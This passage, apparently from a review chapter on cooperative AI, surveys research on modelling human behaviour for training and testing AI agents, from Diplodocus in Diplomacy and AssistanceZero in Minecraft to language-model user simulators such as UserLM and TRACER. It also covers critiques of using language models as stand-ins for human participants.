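In games between artificial agents, the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28 and 29 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for BRBot. However, five of the eight baseline agents in that pool used the same kind of search as Diplodocus, which may have made them unusually suitable opponents. An agent that began with human-trained networks and then continued with ordinary self-play averaged 15 per cent, and it became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. This supports keeping the penalty throughout training rather than only starting from human play.

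A best response to a clone may fall short because the clone makes blunders that people rarely make, and an agent trained against it learns to count on them. A search that lets the simulated players improve on the clone removes many of these blunders. BRBot also had trouble with alliances. One expert who reviewed its games noticed that it signalled friendship to every player at once, so the signals were uninformative.

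Three experts each reviewed seven games by every agent without knowing which agent was which. All of them chose a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. Two thought Diplodocus-Low exceptional or very strong, while the third called it very weak. One expert also complained that Diplodocus-High put little effort into cooperation and fought on alone.

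Those comments suggest that a Diplomacy score is a limited measure of cooperation. Because the scores always add up to 1, any increase in the agent's average lowers the human players' scores. The tournament shows that knowledge of human play helps an agent choose allies and anticipate attacks, but not that people benefit from playing with it.

### Helping people to build houses

In an assistance game, by contrast, a person and an AI assistant share a reward, but at first only the person knows the goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created one in the building game Minecraft. The person sees a plan of a house, and the assistant has to infer the design from what the person builds. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, too many to consider one by one.

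The researchers compared eight human models. Two were synthetic, trained to build by reinforcement learning. Three were clones trained on recordings of five people, who built houses 18 times, nine of them with a human assistant. One clone learned from the solo recordings, one from the assisted recordings and one from both. The last three models each combined one of the clones with a planning search that stayed close to the clone's behaviour, as in the work of Jacob and colleagues. The table compares the synthetic models with the two that used all the recordings.

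| Human model | Prediction error for people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 80% | 95% |

The synthetic models built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. The clone predicted individual actions best but worked at about half the human pace, probably because small errors accumulated. Adding search made the predictions slightly worse but brought the pace close to the participants'.

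Laidlaw and colleagues tried three strengths for the pull towards the clone. The strongest gave the lowest prediction error, 1.91, but built too slowly, completing only 65 per cent of the house in ten minutes. The weakest completed 60 per cent in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for people, and raised the error to 2.28. The team chose the middle setting, which matched the human pace well with only a small loss of accuracy.

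They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others. The models that combined cloning and search produced the best assistants overall, and the synthetic models produced the worst. No people took part, so the comparison shows only which assistants worked well across these models, six of which relied on the same few recordings.

The assistant needed a suitable training method as well as a suitable human model. When the researchers trained an assistant with a clone by ordinary reinforcement learning, it contributed almost nothing, because its early guesses about the house were usually wrong and it learned not to act. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the design and the person's next action separately, then uses these predictions to plan. With the same clone, its assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the clone's building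 actions from 200 to 158.

In the trial with people, the researchers used an AssistanceZero assistant trained with the clone-and-search model from the table. Sixteen participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with this assistant, with an expert human assistant, and with an AI trained to imitate a human assistant, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (p < .05, one-sided test). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were particularly impressed that the assistant often removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two.

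The trial supports the complete method, but it does not show how much the human model contributed. No participant worked with an AssistanceZero assistant trained with a plain clone or a synthetic model. The imitator differed from the successful assistant in both training data and algorithm, so its low rating does not show which human model is best for training.

### When the cloned policy is poor

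Search can compensate for a clone that is less competent than the people it copies. In Minecraft, the clone trained only on the nine solo recordings completed 58 per cent of a house in 20 minutes, and search raised this to 82 per cent. But the clone trained on all 18 recordings reached 91 per cent with search and predicted people better, so search did not make up for all of the missing data.

Chess shows the same weakness on a larger scale. According to Jacob and colleagues, the strongest clone in one series learned from about 10 million games by players rated 1900 to 1999, yet it clearly played below their level except in very fast games. The clones of weaker players seemed to play better than the people they copied, because averaging many people's moves removes their individual mistakes. Search helps the strongest clone match its players but would make the clones of weaker players less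 accurate, since it pushes them towards still better moves.

Search also works less well when the clone has missed something that people do. Suppose the clone gives the bold order in the earlier example a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1. With λ = 0.2, the human-regularised policy chooses it about 13 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent before. If the clone gives it zero probability, the formula never selects it, whatever its value. In Diplomacy agents, search also considers at most 30 likely orders for each player, so it may leave out an order that the network almost never proposes.

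A clone that has learned the wrong convention is harder to correct. For example, the recordings may come from a group that usually attacks in the south, while the agent will play with people who attack in the north. Search does not favour north, because both conventions have the same value when everyone follows them, and the anchor keeps pulling the agent south. Better planning cannot reveal which convention the agent's partners follow, so the developer needs recordings from the group the agent will play with.

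The values used in the search can be wrong as well. The Minecraft participants had a plan to follow, so the researchers could safely assume that they wanted to place the correct blocks. But if some people in a kitchen prefer tomato soup and the reward counts only onion soup, search would move a model of those people away from what they do. Keeping the model closer to the clone would better preserve their preference, but also more of the clone's mistakes.

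### Learning a rule for sharing money

Human models can also help an AI design the rules under which people interact. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used an investment game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent before a sharing rule divides it among them.

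The choice of rule matters because people can profit from others' generosity. If four players each contribute ten coins, the fund grows to 64, and an equal split gives them 16 each. If one contributes nothing, the fund grows to only 48 and everyone receives 12, but that player also keeps their ten coins and finishes with 22. When people played under equal sharing, their contributions fell over time.

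Koster and colleagues recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate their contributions and votes. They then used reinforcement learning to find a sharing rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players. They tested the rule with new groups of people and added those games to the data for the next round of modelling. This is close to the cycle Carroll and colleagues proposed for cooking partners, except that the AI sets the rules and does not play.

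In the final tests, new participants played under two rules and voted for the one they wanted to play again for more money. The learned rule won 66 per cent of the votes against equal sharing and 61 per cent against a rule that paid players in proportion to what they contributed. Its closest rival paid players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, which favours generous players who start with little. The learned rule won 54.5 per cent of the votes against this one. But when three of the players had only two coins each and the fourth had ten, it won 47.4 per cent, which was not reliably different from half.

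The learned rule also took into account how much players gave relative to what they had, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. The researchers trained 61 experienced players for about an hour to divide the money and paid them for each vote they won, but new participants still preferred the AI's rule, by 63 per cent to 37.

To test whether the human recordings mattered, the researchers trained a second rule with virtual players that had learned only to maximise their own earnings. The rest of the training was the same, so this is a cleaner test of human data than the Diplomacy tournament or the Minecraft trial. Among 736 new participants, 57.2 per cent preferred the rule trained with imitations of people (p < .0003).

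The second rule failed when players started with different amounts. It gave most of the money to the three poorer players, who could outvote the richest. But the richest player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less, including the players the rule was meant to favour. When everyone started with the same amount, the two rules performed almost identically, and the one trained on human behaviour received 47.9 per cent of the votes (p = .49). In that simpler setting, players who cared only about their earnings were an adequate substitute for people.

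## The case for simulating people with language models

Koster and colleagues designed a sharing rule using virtual players built from recordings of people playing the same game. For most tasks, nobody has such recordings. For example, a company building a new booking assistant has no record of customers using it. Even if it had a few dozen recordings, a small network like the cooking clones trained on them could not play the customer in a conversation, because people may say anything.

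Language models could solve both problems. Much of the text they learn to predict comes from people asking for help, bargaining, complaining or explaining a choice. A model that predicts such text well has probably learned something about how people behave, including in situations where no researcher has collected data. Unlike a cook in Overcooked, it can talk, so it can stand in for a partner who asks questions or makes promises. A developer can also make it play many kinds of people just by changing the description it receives. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) lists several companies that already sell simulated audiences or users, and research that uses language models in place of survey respondents, students and economic actors.

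How well a simulator works depends on how its developers build it. Some give an ordinary chat assistant a description of a person, while others train a model on thousands of recorded conversations and reward it for acting as the real users did.

### A prompt with a goal and a character

The simplest simulator is a chat assistant instructed to play someone. In τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer using a scenario, a goal and some private facts. The instructions can add a persona, such as an age, an occupation or a short temper. This method requires no training and works for any task the developer can describe.

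The main weakness of this approach is that the model was trained to be a helpful assistant, so the customers it simulates tend to be helpful too. They are patient and consistent, and they volunteer information that real customers would have to look up.

Chi and colleagues also object that a prompt such as "act frustrated" changes what the simulated person says about their mood without linking the mood to what they do next. Their system divides a simulated computer user into modules for perception, memory, mood and choice of action. The module that proposes actions works from the buttons the user has noticed and the procedures they remember. In one demonstration, when a report was unavailable, a user with low initial frustration tried again, while one with high frustration asked for help after one try.

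The system exactly predicted 59.8 per cent of 1,208 recorded actions by people using desktop software. The same language model without the modules, prompted to simulate a user, predicted 53.7 per cent, a difference of 6.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.0 to 9.2). The modules therefore help, but the system still missed about four in ten actions.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) keeps the prompt and uses real conversations to improve it. A short program writes ten personas for each task. It selects each persona's traits from terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity, then turns them into detailed instructions, for example to leave the order number out of the opening message. A language model then repeatedly rewrites the program, and the versions that score best are kept.

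The score has two parts. One is a classifier's estimate of how likely it is that a person wrote the user's messages, based on 19 features such as message length and how often the user pushes back. The other, called coverage, measures whether the ten personas together span the range of real users:

coverage = 1 − *E* / (2*d*), or 0 if this is negative.

Here *d* is the average distance between real conversations in feature space. *E* is the average distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one, plus the average distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one.

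Suppose half of a large group of real users write 5 words a message and half write 25. About half of all pairs of users then differ by 20 words and the rest by 0, so *d* is about 10. If every persona writes 15 words, both averages in *E* are 10 and coverage is 1 − 20/20 = 0. If every persona writes 5 words, the first average is still 10 but the second is 0, and coverage rises to 0.5. Coverage reaches 1 only with a mixture of personas who write 5 words and personas who write 25. Personas that all match the average therefore score low when no real user resembles that average.

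In the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the search raised the classifier's score from 0.11 to 0.78 and coverage from 0.05 to 0.60. Real people scored 0.95 and 0.61. Asking a language model for ten different personas gave only 0.29 and 0.10, so the real conversations added something the model did not produce when asked. A search that began with only polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient users found a similar range of behaviour, which suggests the difficult customers came from the data rather than the starting traits.

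However, a high score from the classifier does not guarantee realistic behaviour. Evolved personas simulating users of a general chatbot scored 0.990, compared with 0.989 for real people. But on a separate measure of how closely their average behaviour matched the human average, the personas scored 49.7 per cent, compared with 81.4 per cent for real people. The classifier had learned to distinguish people from the standard simulator, so a persona could score highly by differing from that simulator, even if it did not behave much like a person.

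### Interviews with a thousand people

A persona usually describes a type of person, but Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried to simulate particular individuals. They interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each, then gave a language model one person's transcript at a time, with instructions to answer as that person would. They did not train the model further, so all the information about the individual came from the prompt.

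The researchers then compared the model's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, with the answers the person had given. People do not always answer the same question in the same way, so even a perfect model of someone's opinions could not match every answer. Park and colleagues therefore asked the participants to take the survey again two weeks later, and measured

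normalised accuracy = (model's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with themselves).

The model's normalised accuracy averaged 85 per cent. This is the share of a person's answers that the model matched, divided by the share that the person repeated two weeks later. It is therefore different from the percentage of answers the model got right. If a person repeats 80 per cent of their own answers and the model matches 68 per cent, the normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85 per cent.

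This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, and few other simulators have met a similar one. But the questions were mostly about attitudes and circumstances, which people can describe in an interview. It may be harder to learn from an interview how someone reacts when a partner blocks their way or breaks a promise. The method also takes two hours of each person's time, though it needs no records of the task the simulated person will later do.

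### Training on psychology experiments

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the language model itself by continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments with about 60,000 participants.

The developers wrote out each session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose. Centaur learned to predict the choices. This is behavioural cloning, but unlike the cooking clones, Centaur started from a model that already contained a great deal of information about language and people, and it learned from many different tasks instead of one. The hope is that it will learn general habits of human decision-making that carry over to tasks outside its training.

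The original study found that Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) later tested Centaur on experiments it had not been trained on. Fine-tuning improved its predictions there too, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10).

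Critics doubt that accurate predictions make Centaur a model of the mind. In *Centaur: A Model without a Theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test in which people usually recall about seven digits, and it recalled up to 256. A simulator can be useful without working like a mind, but a simulated partner who never forgets an instruction would make an assistant that relies on the user's memory look better than it is. Centaur was trained to predict choices in existing experiments, and few of those choices would have revealed that its memory was too good.

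### Learning the user's half of the conversation

Chatbot logs contain a great deal of ordinary conversation, which psychology experiments mostly lack. Developers normally use these logs to train a model to write the assistant's replies. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used them to train a model to write the user's messages instead.

UserLM is a language model trained on 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and ChatGPT. For each conversation, GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted in general terms. UserLM learned to predict each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to produce an end-of-conversation marker after the assistant's last reply, because real users usually leave without saying so.

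The summary has to be vague, because the simulator could copy one that contained everything the user said. Without a summary, the developer could not choose the task.

The researchers compared UserLM with assistants told to act as users. The assistants' instructions included splitting requests over several messages and making occasional typing errors. The table shows the results for the larger version of UserLM.

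| Test | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1 score, out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Keeping to the original request | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |

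In the test of staying in role, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o usually tried to answer, apparently because it had learned to respond helpfully to any question, while UserLM rarely did. An earlier model trained on a different set of conversations did slightly better than UserLM on both this test and the next, so the advantage came from training on users' messages in general.

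Naous and colleagues also had the simulators bring 65 programming and mathematics problems to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant scored 74.6 per cent when GPT-4o played the user but only 57.4 per cent when UserLM did. They present the lower figure as more realistic, which is plausible given UserLM's varied wording and pace. But UserLM could be harder to help without being more realistic. It conveyed somewhat less of the necessary information than GPT-4o and was far more likely to add demands that were not in the task (43.8 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent). No real users attempted these problems in the study, so it cannot show which score is closer to what the assistant would achieve with them.

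### Rewards for a realistic conversation

UserLM learns one message at a time, so, as with the cooking clones, each prediction can be reasonable while the whole conversation is unlike real ones. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found an extreme case in customer-service chats between businesses and users of a mobile app. In the real test conversations, 51.2 per cent of users gave their contact details. A model fine-tuned on 8,040 such conversations did so only 12.2 per cent of the time.

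Chen and colleagues corrected this with reinforcement learning. They had a language model label every turn of the real conversations with a score for the user's level of interest. Their simulator, TRACER, predicts this score as well as the user's reply. It then holds complete conversations with a fixed assistant and earns a reward for following the real user's course. Part of the reward is for ending with the same level of interest. Another part compares the whole sequence:

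*R* = η exp[ −α (*D* + β |*T*′ − *T*|) / *T* ].

*D* is the difference between the real and simulated interest scores, *T* and *T*′ are the lengths of the real and simulated conversations, and α and β are weights. The factor η reduces the reward if the simulated user's interest hardly changes.

Before calculating *D*, the algorithm stretches the sequences to line them up as well as possible while keeping the scores in order. Suppose the real user's scores are 1, 1, 2, 3 and the simulated user's are 1, 2, 3. A turn-by-turn comparison finds differences at the second and third turns, although the two users warmed to the offer in the same way. Matching the simulated user's first turn with the real user's first two turns reduces *D* to 0, leaving only the small penalty for length.

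After this training, 50.5 per cent of the simulated users gave their contact details, and in 79.2 per cent of conversations the simulated user made the same choice as the real one. Other language models, given the same information about the user but not trained on these conversations, matched the real user's choice in 50 to 59 per cent of conversations, hardly better than chance. The rate at which they gave contact details ranged from 5.8 to 79.7 per cent, so a company could reach opposite conclusions about its sales assistant depending on which language model it used to simulate customers.

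The averages match even though the simulation is less accurate for small groups of users. Chen and colleagues sorted the test conversations into groups of about five similar users each, and the simulated agreement rate was off by an average of 16.5 percentage points within these groups. It was too high in some groups and too low in others, so the errors cancel out in the overall average.

In *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach, using 72,296 recorded marketing calls about financial products. Their simulator receives a profile of the customer's circumstances and personality, and a topic that changes during the call. They counted how often real callers moved from one group of topics to another, and used these frequencies to choose what the simulated caller asks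 about next.

After fine-tuning on the real calls, the simulator trains on two kinds of reward. For the whole call, another model infers a profile from what the simulated customer said, and the reward measures how close it is to the intended profile. Each reply also earns

0.30 × coherence + 0.15 × non-repetition + 0.25 × naturalness + 0.30 × relevance to the topic.

Li and colleagues report that the simulator sounded more like natural speech and kept to its profile better than any other they tested.

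The two projects base their rewards on different evidence. TRACER's reward comes mostly from matching what a particular real user did. In Li and colleagues' method, a language model judges whether a reply is coherent and natural, so the simulator learns to produce customer speech that the model rates highly. If the judge gives high ratings to unrealistic replies, reinforcement learning will move the simulator towards them, though fine-tuning on real calls limits this effect.

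### When judges cannot tell the difference

Chen and colleagues showed judges two conversations with the same user profile, one from a real user and one from a simulator, and asked them to pick the human. When the simulator was an ordinary language model, judges were right more than 98 per cent of the time. They found the simulated customers too tidy, too cooperative and too ready to volunteer information. Fine-tuning on real conversations reduced the judges' accuracy to 61.8 per cent, and the complete TRACER method reduced it to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the judges were at most slightly better than chance at telling TRACER from real users.

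*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* showed its judges one retail conversation at a time and asked whether the customer was a person or a bot, with "unsure" as a third option. The judges called the evolved personas human 80.4 per cent of the time, real people 80.0 per cent and the standard simulator 46.5 per cent. This test was much smaller, with 16 judges and 87 conversations after the researchers removed unreliable responses. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 9.5 points for the difference between the two simulators. The improvement over the standard simulator is therefore clear, but the test could easily have missed a moderate gap between the personas and real people.

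These results remove the objection that simulated users are obviously artificial, but they are weaker evidence that the simulators make the same decisions as people. A judge who reads a single conversation can notice odd phrasing or excessive politeness, but can't tell that too many customers accept an offer, because accepting and refusing are both believable in any one case. TRACER passed the judges' test even though its users reached a different outcome from the real ones in a fifth of conversations.

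Only part of that fifth is error, because a real customer might also decide differently on another day. Park and colleagues could allow for such inconsistency because their participants answered the same questions twice. A customer can't have the same conversation for the first time twice, so the highest accuracy a simulator could reach in this task is unknown.

### How training for helpfulness changes the model

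Most simulators start with a chat assistant, because assistants follow instructions and are easy to obtain. Developers first pretrain a base model to predict text, then post-train it into an assistant that follows requests or reasons step by step.

Binz and colleagues measured how post-training affects a model's ability to predict people. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains sessions from hundreds of experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one session, the participant presses one key for real English words and another for made-up ones. They correctly accept "bloodshed" and reject "bunkpunk", but they also reject "seaplane". A good model of this participant should allow for that mistake, even though an assistant should know that "seaplane" is a word.

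The researchers scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the participant's actual response, so a lower score is better. Suppose a person is right nine times in ten. A model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 has an average score of 0.33. One that gives it 0.999 scores 0.69, because each human error raises its score sharply. Both models give the highest probability to the same answer, but the more confident one is a worse model of the person.

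The base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison across three families of openly available models (Qwen, Llama and Olmo). Training to follow instructions worsened predictions by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, training to reason by 0.14 and training to process images by 0.07. Overconfidence does not fully explain the decline, because the post-trained models' most likely answers also matched participants' answers less often.

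The effects are small by the usual standards of psychology, but they have grown. In the Qwen family, the loss from instruction training rose from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-training now loses more of what the base model had learned, but base models improved over the same period, so newer assistants do not necessarily predict people worse than older ones.

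The loss was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases from text, and that training for correct answers then removes them. The loss was smaller in economic games, which are more relevant to cooperative AI. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports an average loss of 0.06 for these games, compared with 0.18 for language experiments.

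A base model may be a better starting point for a simulator than an assistant, but still simulate people poorly without further training. Naous and colleagues measured how well various models predicted what chatbot users would write. Before any training on users' messages, the assistants did better than the base models, perhaps because base models are less familiar with the format of a chat. After the researchers trained both on users' messages, those that had started as base models did better.

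Post-training can also make a model more human-like if its target is human behaviour. Binz and colleagues give the example of Centaur, which did better on new experiments after this kind of training. TRACER started from an instruction-trained model and still reproduced customers' decisions much better than the untrained alternatives did. The problem is therefore what developers usually train models to do in post-training, rather than post-training itself.

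Binz and colleagues also tested personas by adding facts about the participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, in the form of a short interview. This changed the predictions by no more than 0.02 standard deviations, which suggests that a demographic description may not be enough to make a general model simulate a particular person.

However, the models also read the session up to the point of each prediction, including the participant's earlier responses. Someone's first 50 choices may reveal most of what their age and education could add. A simulator that plays a person from the start has no such record. The facts about each participant were also much less detailed than a two-hour interview, so this result does not contradict Park and colleagues' success in simulating individuals.

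### Which human effects reappear

Psych-201 measures how well a model predicts each response. A researcher may care more about whether a simulated group shows the same overall pattern as a human one, such as giving more money when the other player can refuse the offer. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rebuilding 12 published experiments with language models as participants. It scored 45 hypotheses, all supported by later studies with people.

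They tested ten models, each with four kinds of prompt: no description of the participant, an instruction to act as a human participant, added demographic details, and an added life story. Every combination of model and prompt produced 6,588 simulated participants.

For each statistical test, the researchers estimated the probability π_h that the human data show an effect, and the probability π_a that the simulated data do. In the simplest case, the score is the probability that both support the same conclusion:

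π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a).

If π_h is 0.95 and π_a is 0.9, the score is 0.86. If π_a is only 0.1, the score falls to 0.14. Where direction matters, a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect count as three separate conclusions in the formula.

The average score ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, depending on the model and prompt. Many individual tests clearly succeeded or clearly failed, with a quarter scoring above 0.9 and almost a third below 0.1. When people showed an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one.

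One of the effects the models failed to reproduce was the framing effect, in which people tend to choose a safe option when a problem describes outcomes as gains and a risky one when it describes the same outcomes as losses. The models often chose the safe option both times. They did better at reproducing students' belief that their classmates are more comfortable with campus drinking than they are. The simulated students showed the same belief, but the typical gap between their own comfort and the comfort they attributed to classmates was 0.63 points, compared with 1.71 among real students.

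Such errors of size were common. Of the simulated effects that went in the right direction, 54 per cent were less than half or more than twice the size of the published effect. Published effects are themselves often too large. For each of the three hypotheses that Liu and colleagues set out in detail, all the later human estimates are smaller than the original. Simulated effects were more often too large than too small, so comparing them with the later estimates would probably make the models look worse.

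The experiments are also well known, and several date from the 1970s or earlier. The models' training data probably included descriptions of them, so some of the successes may reflect knowledge of the published results. Developers most need simulators for new tasks, which have no published results to draw on. However, many of the models were small or inexpensive versions, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and larger ones might do better.

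Telling a model to act as a human participant did not help on average. It clearly improved the score for 15 hypotheses and clearly lowered it for another 15. Demographic details raised the average score by 0.034, and adding life stories made almost no further difference.

For cooperative AI, the most relevant experiments are the four on strategic interaction, which include bargaining, trusting a stranger with money and choosing whether to cooperate. Scores there ranged from 0.19 to 0.65, a wider spread than in the experiments on individual judgement or social attitudes. Adding life stories to the demographic details sometimes lowered these scores sharply. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.45 to 0.20 on strategic interaction, even though it improved from 0.62 to 0.67 on individual judgement, and Gemma 4 fell from 0.50 to 0.24 on strategic interaction. A developer who chose a prompt because it made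 the model's judgements more human-like could therefore end up with a less realistic partner for a game of trust.

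## The case that models cannot replace people

Some critics accept that language models often predict people's answers well but still object to using them in people's place. They argue that the models misdescribe particular groups, that a simulation with the right average can contain the wrong mix of people, and that simulated people have no say in what developers build. Better models could resolve the first two objections, but the third would apply even to a perfect simulator.

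### Groups as outsiders describe them

A language model learns about a group mostly from text that names it, and outsiders write much of that text. People rarely state their race or disability before giving an opinion on immigration, so the model usually cannot connect what members of a group write with the group's name. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) reasoned in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that a model told to speak as a member of a group would therefore sound like an outsider's impression of one.

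The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves. Others imitated a group they did not belong to; for example, a White person answered as a Black person might. The researchers also told four language models to speak from the perspective of each identity, and collected 100 answers from each source. They used six measures to judge whether a model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. One measure turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then finds the member's answer and the outsider's imitation nearest to the model's answer.

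Four models and six measures give 24 comparisons per question. The table counts those in which the model was significantly closer to the outsiders.

| Identity | What life is like in America (24 comparisons) | Two political questions (48 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Generation Z | – | 27 |
| Woman | – | 26 |

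Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, while others do, and that other people often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When GPT-4 gave views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border, but the study's category included colour-blind people, who can see such pictures clearly.

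The evidence is less uniform than the paper's title implies. Most of the 16 identities did not show the pattern consistently, and several of the political counts are only just over half. The comparisons also reuse the same answers, so the 23 out of 24 are not independent confirmations. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase one positively, so misportrayal seems to depend on how much a question invites people to talk about themselves. It probably matters little when simulating how a cook moves to fetch onions, but much more when simulating a patient who explains what help they want.

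Some of these problems can be fixed. Giving the model a name common among Black Americans, instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman", usually brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, perhaps because writers' names appear beside their text. This method can't be used for traits that names don't indicate, such as blindness. More detailed information about individuals may work more widely. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two-hour interviews Park and colleagues included in their prompts reduced the largest gaps in accuracy between demographic groups.

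Anthis and colleagues also point out that avoiding stereotypes can make a simulation less accurate. About 90 per cent of the executives of the largest American companies are men, so a model that assumes equal numbers of men and women is wrong. But a simulation in which most American pharmacists are men is also wrong, because about 60 per cent are women. Developers therefore need data about the group in question rather than a general rule for or against stereotypes.

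### Differences within a group

Wang and colleagues found that the models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five options, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Models answering as non-binary people often described how hard it was to have their pronouns ignored. One real participant gave a more complicated account and used both "he" and "they".

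A flattened model can misrepresent people even when it gets every group's average right. In an invented example with two groups of equal size, half of group A answers 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 and half answers 4, while half of group B answers 3 and half answers 5. A flattened model gives everyone the average for their group, which is 3 in A and 4 in B. The variance of its answers is 0.25, compared with 1.25 among the people themselves. A random member of A gives a higher answer than a random member of B one time in four, but this never happens in the simulation, so a modest difference between the groups looks like a rule without exceptions.

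Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the way language models learn. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the text that comes next, and they argue that this favours the most common answer. That explanation is doubtful. If 60 per cent of a group agrees with a statement and the model gives agreement a probability *q*, its average loss is

−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*),

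which is lowest when *q* is 0.6, not 1. A model that learned this exactly, and chose its answers with those probabilities, would reproduce the split (though, like the cooking clone that picks a new direction at every step, it might not keep one person's answers consistent).

Training for helpfulness is a more likely cause. Binz and colleagues found that it makes models worse at predicting people, and Wang and colleagues suspect it is the cause in the GPT models. All four models in Wang and colleagues' study had been further trained as chatbots, so the study cannot separate the two explanations. The difference matters because developers can change or skip this further training much more easily than they can avoid training on text.

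Turning up the randomness of GPT-4's output made its answers incoherent before they became as varied as people's. But a developer who only wants many kinds of test user, and does not claim that they represent anyone, can give the model random personal details, such as having a cat and liking chicken and rice, instead of labels for race or gender. The random details usually produced at least as wide a range of answers.

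### A game in which GPT-4 always chose 19

The difference between an average and the population it summarises is easiest to measure in a game with few choices. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) had pairs of students play such a game in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*. Each player requests between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one shekel less than the other player's.

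The safe choice is 20. A player who expects the other to choose 20 should choose 19, a player who expects 19 should choose 18, and so on, so the number indicates how many steps ahead someone has thought. The table shows the percentage of 108 students who chose each number. The last column, calculated from those percentages, shows what each request would earn on average against one of these students.

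| Request | Students | Average earnings against a student |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 6% | 22.4 |
| 11 to 15 | 14% | 16.2 at most |

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, had eight language models play the game 1,000 times each, and all eight models' choices differed significantly from the students'. GPT-4 chose 19 every time, and Claude 3 Opus almost always did. Claude 3 Sonnet almost always chose 20, but when the researchers repeated the experiment months later, it had switched to 19. GPT-3.5's choices were more spread out than the students' (a standard deviation of 2.6, compared with 2.0) and lower on average (15.5, compared with 17.1).

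An agent that practised with GPT-4 would learn to request 18 shekels and expect to earn 38 a game. With the students, it would earn 20.4 a game, whereas requesting 17 would have earned it 23.0.

A model that matches only people's average behaviour can also mislead developers. An agent trained with a simulated player who always requests 17, close to the students' average, learns to request 16. This is nearly the best choice with real students, but it earns 36 in simulation and only 22.4 with them. The developer would end up with a fairly good agent but greatly overestimate how well it works with people.

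Gao and colleagues tried to make the models more human-like, but asking them to reason step by step or giving them the demographic details of 143 additional participants rarely helped. When the prompt included sample answers, the models mostly copied them. Centaur, the model trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, gave more varied answers, but they still differed significantly from the students' answers.

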